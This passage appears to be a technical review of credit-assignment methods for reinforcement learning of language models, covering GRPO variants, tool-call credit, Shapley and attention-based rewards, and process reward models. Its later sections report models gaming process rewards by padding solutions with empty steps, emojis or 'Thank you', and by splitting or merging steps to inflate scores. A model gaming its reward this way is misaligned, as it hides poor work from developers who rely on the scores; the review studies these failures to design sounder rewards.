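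RREDCoT requires no extra text generation. The usual alternative has the model finish its reasoning many times from each boundary and counts how often it succeeds. For one attempt at each of 500 math problems, with 20 completions from each of up to 40 boundaries, that took about 80 GPU-hours. RREDCoT took about 0.3 GPU-hours, and its scores correlated fairly well with the sampled ones, especially toward the end of the reasoning.

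Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. It counts only the reference solutions, so it underestimates the chance of success when the model could also solve the problem another way. For example, if the reference proof uses similar triangles and the model is making good progress with coordinates, the probability of the reference solution may fall. The researchers expect such cases to be rare in their data but say the differences could then be "nonsensical."

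In the main experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps and gave it eight attempts at each test question:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.908 |
| AIME25 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.583 |
| AIME26 | 0.267 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Minerva | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| MATH500 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.823 |

RREDCoT scored higher than GRPO on four of the five benchmarks and lower on AIME25. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so the two methods differed by just four of 240 attempts on AIME25 and 14 on AIME24. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation for the same number of steps. The two runs used different learning rates, which the researchers had chosen separately for each method. They also seem to have used different rewards, with GRPO relying on a program that checked the answers and RREDCoT on the probability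 of the reference answer. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the redistribution.

### Do the weights meet the conditions?

RREDCoT's update multiplies each token's gradient by the episode's usual credit and by a weight σ. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that the weights must add up to 1 over the response, and that RUDDER's theorem then guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. In their notation, GRPO meets this condition because each token in an n-token response has a weight of 1/n. They say that two variants, BNPO and Dr. GRPO, change the optimal policy because their weights don't add up to 1. BNPO divides by the number of tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO by the maximum number allowed.

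But the theorem applies to rewards that training sums into a return. RREDCoT applies its weights to an advantage that training has already computed, so it is a form of advantage redistribution. The ordinary policy gradient gives every token the full advantage, so its weights sum to the number of tokens, not to 1.

The charge therefore seems backward, at least for Dr. GRPO. Dividing every token's credit by the same constant changes the size of the update but not its direction. BNPO's divisor varies between batches, but all tokens in a batch share it, so in large batches it behaves almost like a constant. Dividing by response length, in contrast, makes each token's weight depend on what the model wrote. Suppose a 100-token approach succeeds 60 percent of the time and a 1,000-token approach 80 percent, while other attempts fail and bring the group mean down to 0.3. The token that commits the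 model to the short approach gets an average credit of (0.6 − 0.3)/100 = 0.003, and the one that commits it to the long approach gets (0.8 − 0.3)/1,000 = 0.0005. The update therefore favors the short approach even though it succeeds less often and the weights in every response add up to 1.

RREDCoT's weights don't always add up to 1 either. In the main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues divided the raw scores by their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. If three segments change the probability by +0.5, −0.3 and +0.4, this sum is 1.2, and the weights are about 0.42, −0.25 and 0.33, which add up to 0.5.

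The negative weight also causes a problem in failed attempts. In a successful attempt, it discourages the segment that made the right answer less likely, as it should. But if GRPO gives a failed attempt an advantage of −0.58, that segment gets a credit of −0.25 · −0.58 = +0.15, while the segment that helped most gets −0.24. Applied as written, the formula would reinforce the harmful segment and discourage the helpful one.

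A smaller experiment used a softmax instead, which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Positive weights preserve the sign of the advantage, but they still depend on the model's actions and can favor the worse action, as in the example where checking the stock first had half the weight of writing the exchange at once. Each segment's weight also depends on later segments, because the softmax normalizes over all the scores in the response. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than a GRPO-trained model on three of five benchmarks and worse on two.

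The raw differences could meet RUDDER's conditions if training used them as rewards. Each depends only on the reasoning so far and a fixed reference, and a final correction would make the total equal the real score. The reward-to-go for a segment would then be the score minus the estimate from before that segment. That estimate is a valid baseline, so even the bias from missing solutions would only add noise.

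### Shapley values and attention

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the outcome among the agent's actions with Shapley values. This rule from game theory gives each player the average difference they make by joining, over all the orders in which the players could join. To measure an action's effect, the method simulates the episode with some actions redrawn from a baseline policy. It keeps the environment's random events the same wherever the state and action match the original, so that an action gets no credit for luck.

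An episode's credits add up to its outcome minus the outcome of an episode in which every action was redrawn from a baseline policy. During training, Li and colleagues use the current policy as the baseline, so the two outcomes have the same average. The expected total is therefore zero for every policy, and the credits aren't return-equivalent to the original reward.

Li and colleagues also state that multiplying each step's gradient by its own credit leaves the expected update unchanged. This doesn't seem to hold in general. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices at random, sees whether the first was right before making the second, and gets a reward of 1 only if both are right. Their formula gives each choice 0.375 if both are right. If only the first is right, it gives the first 0.125 and the second −0.375. So when the first choice is right, getting the second right raises the outcome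 by 1 but raises the second choice's credit by only 0.75, because the other 0.25 goes to the first choice. As with R/4, part of an action's effect ends up in the credit of an earlier step, though in this case that only makes the update smaller.

*ATTNSR* (2026) keeps the outcome reward and adds step rewards based on the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It traces attention backward from the final step to estimate each step's relevance, and gives more relevant steps larger rewards. These rewards are positive if the outcome reward R was above a running average and negative if it was below. They sum to 0.25 · C · (R − average), where C ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when attention is concentrated and consistent across layers.

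The researchers state that this doesn't guarantee the same optimal policy. If C were constant, the extra reward would only rescale the outcomes. But C depends on the model's attention, which training can change. With a running average of 0.5, a policy that succeeds 76 percent of the time with C = 1 has a higher expected return (0.76 + 0.25 · 0.26 = 0.825) than one that succeeds 80 percent of the time with C = 0 (0.80).

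The method still reduced failures on ALFWorld, from 24 of 274 tasks with PPO to 8. A control that simply gave larger rewards to later steps had 21 failures. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the method produced no detectable gain. Each result comes from a single training run, and the control also left out C, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention.

### Keeping only the average fixed

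Other methods divide the advantage among tokens and keep its average the same. As with the hint-based weights described earlier, a fixed average doesn't preserve the direction of the update. Credits of 1 and 1 have the same average as credits of 2 and 0, but with 2 and 0 the model learns nothing from the second token.

In *MEMCALIB*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use such a method to teach models how much weight to give stored facts about a user or task. They remove facts from the prompt, measure how this changes the probability of each token in the response, and move credit toward the tokens that the facts seem to have influenced. The multipliers applied to the advantage average 1 over the response and are never negative, so they can't reverse its sign. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method scored 79.5 out of 100 on the researchers' main measure, compared with 67.6 for GRPO and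 72.3 for a variant that separates the types of error but shares credit equally among tokens. The researchers note that their way of locating influence may not always be accurate.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea within each turn. Its method, MPO, computes one advantage for the turn, then adds token-level corrections that average zero. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 48.1 percent of tasks with the corrections and 41.8 percent without them. Doubling the corrections lowered the result to 45.1 percent. Each result comes from one training run.

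Because MPO adds the corrections instead of multiplying, a token's credit can have the opposite sign from the turn's advantage. This happens in an example that Ren and colleagues use against ordinary token-level estimates. In a turn of four tokens, the first token chooses between outcomes worth 0.55 and 0.45, and the other three follow automatically. The critic is right at the start of the turn but is off by 0.2 in the middle, predicting 0.35 after the better choice and 0.65 after the worse one. The advantage for the whole turn is correct, at +0.05 for the better choice. But with the settings from their main experiments, MPO gives the four tokens about −0.08, +0.08, +0.09 and +0.10. These average +0.05, but the update discourages the better choice because the agent only had a choice at the first token, which gets negative credit.

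## Equal credit for every turn: tool calls under GRPO

The methods above are meant to improve on GRPO, which gives every token in an episode the same advantage. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces a common training failure to this equal credit. In this failure, an agent learning to use tools over several turns often improves at first and then gets worse, although the task and scoring stay the same.

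The researchers reproduced the failure with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that solved math problems. In each turn, the model could run Python code or give its final answer. Its accuracy on validation problems rose to 39.0 percent at training step 200, then fell to 26.6 percent at step 500, below the reference score of 35 percent without tools.

| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
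| Episodes with at least one tool call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct episode | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect episode | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The model used tools about as often as before, but more of its calls failed, and the additional failed calls were in episodes that ended with a wrong answer.

### Three ways for tool credit to turn negative

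The study's version of GRPO differs from the basic one in two ways. When it computes the mean and standard deviation of a group's scores, it counts each episode's score once per turn, so an episode with four turns counts twice as much as one with two. It also averages the update over all tokens in the batch, which the researchers call token-mean aggregation.

Let mᵢ be the number of tool-call tokens in episode i, Aᵢ the episode's advantage and N the total number of tokens. The summed credit on tool calls is then

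C = (1/N) · Σᵢ mᵢAᵢ

Proposition 3.1 of the study concerns a group with both correct and incorrect episodes, scored 1 and 0. For such a group,

C = (Mσ/N) · (m̄⁺ − m̄⁻)

where M is the number of turns in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m̄⁺ and m̄⁻ are the average numbers of tool tokens per turn in correct and incorrect episodes. Tool credit is therefore negative exactly when incorrect episodes contain more tool tokens per turn. The share of correct episodes affects the size of C but not its sign.

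Suppose three correct episodes each have 2 turns and 10 tool tokens, and one incorrect episode has 4 turns and 40 tool tokens. Six of the ten turns belong to correct episodes, so the mean reward per turn is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The advantage is (1 − 0.6)/0.49 = +0.82 for turns in correct episodes and (0 − 0.6)/0.49 = −1.22 for turns in the incorrect one. The 30 tool tokens in correct episodes contribute +24.5, and the 40 in the incorrect episode contribute −49.0. Before division by N, the sum is about −24.5, even though three of the four episodes succeeded.

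The gap m̄⁺ − m̄⁻ averaged −24 tokens per turn in the first 200 steps of the training run and −122 after that. Summed tool credit was negative in 80.8 percent of the 500 batches.

The researchers' second mechanism is length weighting. Averaging over tokens gives long episodes more influence than short ones, and incorrect episodes tended to be long. The researchers recomputed tool credit for the same batches, weighting each episode equally. In 73.6 percent of all batches, credit was positive with equal weighting and negative with length weighting. The reverse was true in 1 percent.

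The third mechanism is that failed calls lead to more calls. At the end of training, when the first call in an episode failed, the model called the tool again in the next turn 89 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent after a successful first call. The median episode continued for 2,048 tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. If the final answer is wrong, every retry gets the same negative advantage, including one that fixes the code.

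### The baseline at later turns

A retry begins from a worse position than the episode did, but GRPO still compares its outcome with the average from the start. Mishra and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. Let v(s) be the policy's average future reward from state s. For action a at turn h, GRPO's credit is on average

r₁ + … + r_{h−1} + Q(s_h, a) − v(s₀)

where the r terms are rewards from earlier turns. The true advantage is Q(s_h, a) − v(s_h). The difference between the two is

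Bias_h = r₁ + … + r_{h−1} + v(s_h) − v(s₀)

This expression doesn't contain *a*, so the error acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. Mishra and colleagues prove this property of baselines earlier in the same paper, and OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an online course, proves the corresponding result for past rewards.

The error does add noise. The exchange agent can check the stock first, with an 80 percent chance of success, or write at once, with a 60 percent chance. If it picks each equally often, v(s_h) is 0.7, and if v(s₀) is 0.3, the error is 0.4. GRPO's average credits are then +0.5 for checking first and +0.3 for writing at once, while the true advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. With either baseline, the logit for checking first (the model's raw score for that option, before conversion to a probability) changes by 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05 on average. But the variance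 of a single update is 0.09 with GRPO's baseline and 0.05 with the correct one, so GRPO needs 1.8 times as many episodes to estimate the average change with the same precision.

### What a negative sum implies

The same argument limits what one can conclude from the sign of summed tool credit, because adding a constant to every advantage changes the sum but not the expected update. The sign can also depend on how one counts turns. If the incorrect episode in the example had 16 tool tokens instead of 40, the sum would be +4.9 under the study's method and −10.4 under basic GRPO, which counts each score once per episode.

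Training can also make tool calls more frequent when the sum is negative. Suppose an agent solves 40 percent of its problems. After a failed call, it retries nine times in ten. It succeeds 20 percent of the time when it retries and 10 percent when it answers immediately. With a baseline of 0.4, the average credit is −0.2 for a retry and −0.3 for an immediate answer. In ten such episodes, the nine retries lower the logit for retrying by 9 · 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.18. The one immediate answer raises it by 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27, because making that answer less likely makes a retry more likely. The logit rises by 0.09 overall, so the agent becomes more likely to retry, which is the better action, even though retries get negative credit on average.

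This correction works only if the sample includes the alternative. About 35 percent of the time, a sample of ten episodes contains no immediate answer, and the update then makes retrying less likely. Something similar could happen within a call. As *EviRover* (2026) notes, a negative advantage lowers the chosen token's logit relative to all competing tokens, some of which may produce broken code. This could explain why the model in the study kept calling its tool but wrote worse calls. But credit sums and success rates can't show whether the updates moved probability from working to broken code.

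The timing also makes the sum a poor predictor of the decline. Incorrect episodes already had more tool tokens per turn in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was still rising. The gap widened later, but that may be partly a result of the decline, since failing code leads to retries and longer episodes.

In *TAPO* (2026), a study of search agents that work with images and text, the number of tool calls did fall under GRPO. *TAPO* blames the negative credit that useful calls receive in failed episodes, which is the same diagnosis as in the other study, where tool use held steady.

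### What does distort the update

The policy gradient sums over every token, and averaging over a large batch hardly changes its direction. By this standard, equal weight per episode is a distortion, although it is the neutral choice in the comparison behind the 73.6 percent and the scheme that made tool credit look positive. Equal weight per episode divides credit by episode length, which can favor a short approach over a more successful long one, as in the earlier example with 100 and 1,000 tokens. It also penalizes tokens in long failures less than tokens in short ones, as Shen and colleagues point out.

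*EviRover* argues the opposite. GRPO centers its advantages so that positive and negative credit balance across episodes, and token averaging upsets that when failures are longer. But a constant imbalance acts like a shifted baseline, so in large batches it adds noise rather than bias. The noise may still matter, especially if a few very long episodes dominate a batch.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weight per episode with token averaging on two models and two sets of math problems. At the end of training, equal weight per episode had higher average accuracy in three of the four combinations, and token averaging in the other. The paper's own method averages the tokens of successful and failed responses separately, then weights each average by its number of responses. It scored highest in three of the four combinations.

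The method also preserves the ranking of actions if groups are large. It multiplies the credit for successes by one constant and the credit for failures by another. An action that succeeds with probability Q then has an expected credit of Qu − (1 − Q)v, where u and v are positive and the same for every action. This increases with Q, so actions that are more likely to succeed still get more credit on average.

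Normalization distorts how much weight each task gets. For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a task's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's success rate. A task that the agent solves 2 percent of the time gets about 3.6 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. Training therefore follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. The ranking of actions within a task stays the same, but if improving on one task makes the model worse at another, training may settle on a different compromise than it would without normalization.

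Counting scores once per turn adds a smaller distortion, because an episode's own length then affects its baseline. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of episode i equals

(M₋ᵢ/M) · (Rᵢ − μ₋ᵢ)

where M₋ᵢ is the number of turns in the other episodes and μ₋ᵢ is their average score per turn. In a group of eight where the other seven episodes have two turns each, the first factor is 14/16 = 0.88 for a two-turn episode and 14/18 = 0.78 for a four-turn one. This is a weight that depends on the agent's actions, although it approaches 1 as the group grows.

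The effect of small groups on basic GRPO is easy to overstate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that contain both successes and failures, because only these groups affect the weights. If the agent solves a task 5 percent of the time, a mixed group of eight attempts has a mean reward of at least 0.125, so every advantage in it is too low. A correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 0.95, and an incorrect one gets −0.145 instead of −0.05.

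Incorrect answers get zero in the groups where every attempt fails. Averaged over all groups, incorrect answers get −0.044 and correct answers get 0.83, both 7/8 of their true values. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unbiased over all groups. Without division by the standard deviation, small groups only reduce the expected update by an eighth, for easy and hard tasks alike. With that division, they also change how much weight a task gets, because the standard deviation comes from the same few scores.

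Clipping matters once training reuses a batch for several updates. It usually stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has risen 20 percent above its value when sampled. A token can then go from 60 to 72 percent but only from 1 to 1.2 percent, so clipping tends to hold back rare actions. Proposition 3.1 covers only the first update on fresh episodes, where clipping has no effect.

Some methods compute one correction for the whole response instead. *ReSPO* (2026) describes a bias in one of them, GSPO, which takes the Tth root of the ratio between a T-token response's new and old probabilities. If the average token has become 1 percent more likely, a 100-token response is about 2.7 times as likely as before and a 1,000-token response more than 20,000 times, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. Taking the root limits noise, but it also weakens the correction for old data as responses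 get longer.

### Does correcting tool credit change the objective?

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), a method with three parts. One part, Advantage Projection, averages the advantages of all tool tokens in a group and, if the average is negative, adds the same amount to each advantage to bring the average to zero. In the example with four episodes, the average is −24.5/70 = −0.35, so adding 0.35 gives tool tokens +1.17 in correct episodes and −0.87 in the incorrect one. The difference between these two values stays the same, and all other tokens keep their advantages.

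Once the model has started a call, every token it can choose gets the same addition, so the addition works much like a baseline. At the start of the call, however, the model could instead answer without the tool and get nothing extra, so the addition there is a bonus for using the tool. With the example's standard deviation of 0.49, a bonus of 0.35 outweighs a 17-percentage-point difference in success, so training could favor the tool even when answering directly works better. The method never applies an opposite correction when average tool credit is positive. Excluding the token that opens a call from the projection would remove most of this bias.

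The second part, Decision Contrast, can offset the bonus. It compares the average scores of episodes with and without tools on the same problem, then shifts credit at the opening of a tool call or a direct answer toward whichever did better. It has no effect if all episodes used tools or none did. The third part, Supervised Replay, adds a term to the training objective that trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier correct episodes. TACA as a whole therefore optimizes something other than the average score.

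It nevertheless improved accuracy. Averages over six math benchmarks were:

| Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6% | 15.2% |

On WebShop, success rose from 56.8 to 67.2 percent. With the smallest Qwen model, removing any one part of TACA lowered the math average to between 30.2 and 30.6 percent. Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by standard deviation and by response length, reached only 29.0 percent. The researchers leave variation between training runs for later work. The tests don't separate the bonus for starting a call from the harmless addition within it, so they can't show that negative tool credit caused the decline.

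Another comparison suggests that the bonus may have mattered. In the first 100 steps of training, a model trained with ReTool, another method for tool use, called tools in 1.5 percent of episodes and answered 49.2 percent of the training problems correctly. With TACA, the figures were 75.8 and 48.1 percent. The ReTool model earned slightly more reward while rarely using tools, so the training reward did not favor tool use. On the test benchmarks, however, TACA scored 33.2 percent and ReTool 28.6. Encouraging tool use may have helped by changing what the model learned, even if the original credit was correct for the training problems.

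### Step rewards from shared beginnings

Steps that get equal credit within an episode can still get different total credit across episodes. Suppose four attempts at the keyboard exchange start with an identical customer lookup, and one succeeds. The lookup gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, for a total of zero. If the successful attempt and one failed attempt then retrieve the right order, that retrieval gets a total of +1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15, and the wrong retrieval in the other two gets −1.15.

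Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO is equivalent to a method that scores each shared beginning by the average outcome of the episodes that contain it, provided that training averages over tokens and makes one update per batch. In a training run on math problems with six attempts each, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some attempts with a shared beginning, though a few words in common are enough to count.

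The advantages on the shared lookup no longer cancel if each episode has equal weight, because each token's advantage is then divided by the length of its episode. If the successful exchange took 1,000 tokens and the three failures took 500 each, the lookup gets a net 1.73/1,000 − 3 · 0.58/500 = −0.0017 per token, even though all four attempts contain it.

Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in these hidden rewards. If most continuations of a promising beginning fail, GRPO makes that beginning less likely, and the effect grows with the number of episodes that share it. In a test with a small model, one path through a tree earned 1, other paths with the same first step earned −1, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. By the end of training, GRPO never chose the best path, while their variant, λ-GRPO, chose it 75 percent of the time. GRPO was following the correct gradient, because the best path's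 first step led to worse results on average under the current policy. The best policy had not changed, but training with GRPO didn't reach it.

λ-GRPO divides each token's credit by the number of episodes that share it, so common and rare actions count equally. It beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on math benchmarks, but the division is another weight that depends on the action. Suppose the exchange agent checks the stock first in nine episodes out of ten, with the average credits of +0.5 for checking and +0.3 for writing at once. GRPO changes the logit for checking by 9 · 0.1 · 0.5 − 0.9 · 0.3 = +0.18. With λ-GRPO, the nine checks count as one, and the change is 0.05 − 0.27 = −0.22. The better action becomes less likely because it is already common.

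### The cost of routine turns

Once episodes diverge, the credit assigned to their steps no longer cancels within a group, and equal credit depends on averaging over many groups. This takes a lot of compute if most turns are routine, as Pernot and Retault found in a toy maze where a few doors matter and all paths between them are equivalent.

With 50 routine turns for every important one, a perfect critic had 17.4 times GRPO's signal-to-noise ratio, compared with 2.3 times when every turn mattered. The effect on training was much smaller. GRPO needed about 2.1 times as many training steps as a method with an estimated critic when most turns were routine, and about the same number when every turn mattered.

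Pernot and Retault didn't test language-model agents, where the gap may be smaller still. If a model almost always writes a routine call the same way, the gradient for that call is close to zero and adds little noise. Equal credit should therefore do the most harm in tasks where the agent still varies its routine steps and only a few decisions affect the result.

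## Adding up scores for steps: padding and empty reasoning

A developer can score each turn separately instead of giving every turn equal credit. A process reward model reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step, often from 0 to 1. The developer then adds these scores to the outcome reward or uses them in its place. Most of the evidence on the effects of this training comes from math problems, where a "step" is a line or paragraph of a written solution.

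### Where the scores come from

A process reward model learns from labeled steps. People can provide the labels by reading each step and marking it right or wrong, but this is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScalePRM* that PRM800K, the most widely used collection, needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems.

The other common source of step labels is outcomes. A language model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and a program checks the final answers. The label can be the share of continuations that end correctly, which estimates the chance of success from that point. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a coarser rule, labeling a step correct if any of eight sampled continuations reached the right answer. This rule labels a step correct 57 percent of the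 time when each continuation has a 10 percent chance of success, and 94 percent of the time when that chance is 30 percent.

Human labels record whether a step is correct, while outcome labels depend on whether continuations from that step succeed. An outcome label may therefore mark a mistake as correct because the continuations repair it, or a sound step as incorrect because the rest of the problem is too hard. Neither label measures what the step contributed. A person can mark a line of algebra as correct even if it doesn't help. If a solution is going well, an empty remark doesn't change the chance of success, so it can get the same high outcome label as the useful step before it.

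### Why a sum pays for length

If every step scores 0.9, a five-step solution totals 4.5 and a fifty-step solution totals 45. In Gao and colleagues' training runs, a right answer added 5 to the reward and each step added at most 1, so six extra steps at 0.9 added more than a right answer did. The best policy under such a reward is to keep writing steps until the length limit.

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. When they added the step scores to the reward for success, the model wrote more and shorter steps, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. One solution to a question about the tenth term of a sequence began with steps such as "Understand pattern," which scored 0.98. Much later steps included an emoji, "ready" and "nothing," which scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The solution's total return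 was 146.42, and since no step can earn more than 1, it must have had more than 140 steps.

The reward model correctly gave the last steps low scores, but the scores were still positive. At 0.12 each, 42 empty steps add up to as much reward as a right answer.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Success only | 30.6% |
| Success + step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
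| Success + step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Success + step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Success + step scores with both | 31.4% |

Normalizing the step scores, as DeepSeekMath does, only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7 percent after two epochs and 12.4 percent after five. Normalized scores average about zero, but the model still gains reward each time it repeats a step that scores above average.

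### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Let p_k be the score of step k in a solution with K steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η and removes whatever is still positive:

reward for step k = min(p_k − η, 0)

With η at 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets 0, and one that scores 0.12 gets −0.68. No step can get a positive reward, so padding can't raise the return. But each extra step risks a penalty, which creates an incentive to write fewer steps.

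Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own:

reward for step k = p_k − p_{k+1}, if k < K − 1

reward for step K − 1 = p_{K−1}

reward for step K = 0

These rewards telescope, as shaping rewards do. Every score after the first either cancels or is left out, so the return is p₁ plus the reward for success, no matter how many steps the solution has.

But Delta subtracts in the opposite order from potential-based shaping. With shaping, the reward-to-go at step k contains −p_{k−1}, which acts as a baseline, whereas with Delta it contains +p_k, the score of the step itself. An earlier reward contains −p_k, which would cancel this bonus, but the reward-to-go excludes earlier rewards.

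Suppose the model is partway through a solution and has an 80 percent chance of being right, whether it finishes in the next step or first writes an empty step that scores 0.9. The expected return is the same either way, but the expected reward-to-go is not. It is 5 · 0.8 = 4.0 for finishing, because the last step gets no score, and 0.9 + 4.0 = 4.9 for the empty step. The update therefore still favors padding, even though the objective doesn't. Unlike with the plain sum, the bonus for padding doesn't grow with the number of steps that follow, which may be why training with Delta was stable.

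Clip and Delta prevented the damage but improved little on rewarding success alone. Using both raised accuracy by 0.86 points, solving 43 more of the 5,000 test problems. On five other Qwen models, the change ranged from −0.42 to +0.68 points.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. They trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and found that summed scores taught a 7-billion-parameter model to discuss a problem without solving it. Their reward model gives negative scores to wrong steps. The following made-up solution has three planning steps, followed by two calculations that are wrong:

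| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| 2. Plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3. Plan | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. Calculate | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 5. Calculate | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the first planning steps positive returns and the calculations negative ones. After many such failures, the model plans more and calculates less.

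Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return from step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one is held responsible for it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight before adding them up as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A low T puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the scores in the table add up to −0.58, close to the true minimum of −0.6.

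Giving steps after the worst one a return of 0 works only if bad steps score below zero. If the worst step so far scored 0.2, a following step that scores 0.9 gets a return of 0, but one that scores 0.1 becomes the new minimum and gets 0.1, so the update would favor the worse step.

Min-form also replaces the objective. Suppose one approach to a problem is right 90 percent of the time but includes an unusual step that scores 0.3, and another is right 60 percent of the time with no step below 0.8. Min-form gives the second approach the higher score. Cheng and colleagues borrowed the rule from the task of choosing the best of several finished solutions, where developers often use a process reward model to rank each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

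Their 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed at training step 25 when they summed the scores, even if they also rewarded right answers. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 before training. With min-form, training stayed stable for at least 200 steps. The table gives the average scores of the best saved version of each model:

| Model | Before training | Right answers only | Process scores only (min-form) | Process scores + answers for 10% of problems |
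|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best with all three models, although the 53.3 depends heavily on one small test. On AMC23, which has 40 questions, that model answered 33 correctly, while the models trained on either reward alone each answered 24. On the other four benchmarks, its average was less than a point above theirs. With process scores, the models also reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30 percent of the training steps, but this leaves out the cost of the human labels behind the scores.

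### Three ways to exploit the scores

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits, and only the first, thinking without solving, comes from the sum.

In the second case, the model put its whole solution into a single step. The cause was a baseline that subtracted the average step score of the other solutions once for every remaining step. If that average is 0.1, the first step of a ten-step solution loses 1.0, while a one-step solution loses only 0.1. A valid baseline can't depend on how many steps the model goes on to write. Subtracting the same number from every token's return, regardless of the number of steps, solved the problem.

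In the third, the model stopped attempting the problem and wrote "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right and scores each step using only the text so far, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if no solution follows. This failure occurred in every run that used only process scores, even with min-form. In one such run, it began at training step 270.

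Taking the minimum encourages stopping early, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the example above, the three planning steps alone have a minimum of 0.9, higher than the −0.6 for the full attempt or the score of a correct solution with a step at 0.5. Min-form stops ordinary failures from pushing the model toward planning, but once the model tries stopping early, min-form reinforces it. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems helped because "Thank you" always fails that check.

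### Averages that split steps or merge them

Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for length, but the model can still gain by changing where one step ends and the next begins. Rahman and colleagues observed this both toward more steps and toward fewer. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter math model, with a second language model as the reward model. The reward model wrote a judgment of every step and then a verdict on the whole solution. It was trained on labels from another language model, which checked each solution 16 times, and each step's label was decided by majority vote.

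One of their rewards combined the share of correct steps with the verdict:

reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here k of the n steps are correct, and y is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. The model learned to split simple operations into many steps. For example, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, and reached the same correct answer both times.

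Splitting correct steps into smaller ones raises the reward because it dilutes mistakes. If nine of ten steps are correct, k/n is 0.9. Splitting the nine correct steps into 39 raises it to 39/40, or 0.975. With a positive verdict, the reward rises only from 0.96 to 0.99, but GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt gets a positive verdict and half of them split their steps this way, the advantages are +1 for splitting and −1 for not splitting, the same as if half the attempts had been right and half wrong.

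Another reward gave each step +1/K if it was correct and −1/K if it was not, where K is the number of steps. This time, the model merged its whole solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full 1, while each correct step in a multi-step solution earns only 1/K. That can't be the whole explanation, because the steps of a fully correct solution earn 1 in total however many there are.

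The rest comes from the same kind of baseline that caused a problem in PURE. The method subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward and then adds up the results from the current step onward, so the average is subtracted more times in a solution with more steps. Suppose 15 attempts have ten correct steps each, one attempt merges its work into a single correct step, and each attempt's step rewards total 1. The average step reward is about 0.106. Before division by the standard deviation, the first step of a long solution gets 1 − 10 · 0.106 = −0.06, and the merged solution gets 1 − 0.106 = +0.89. Merging also hid mistakes, since the reward model usually evaluated only the first part of a merged step.

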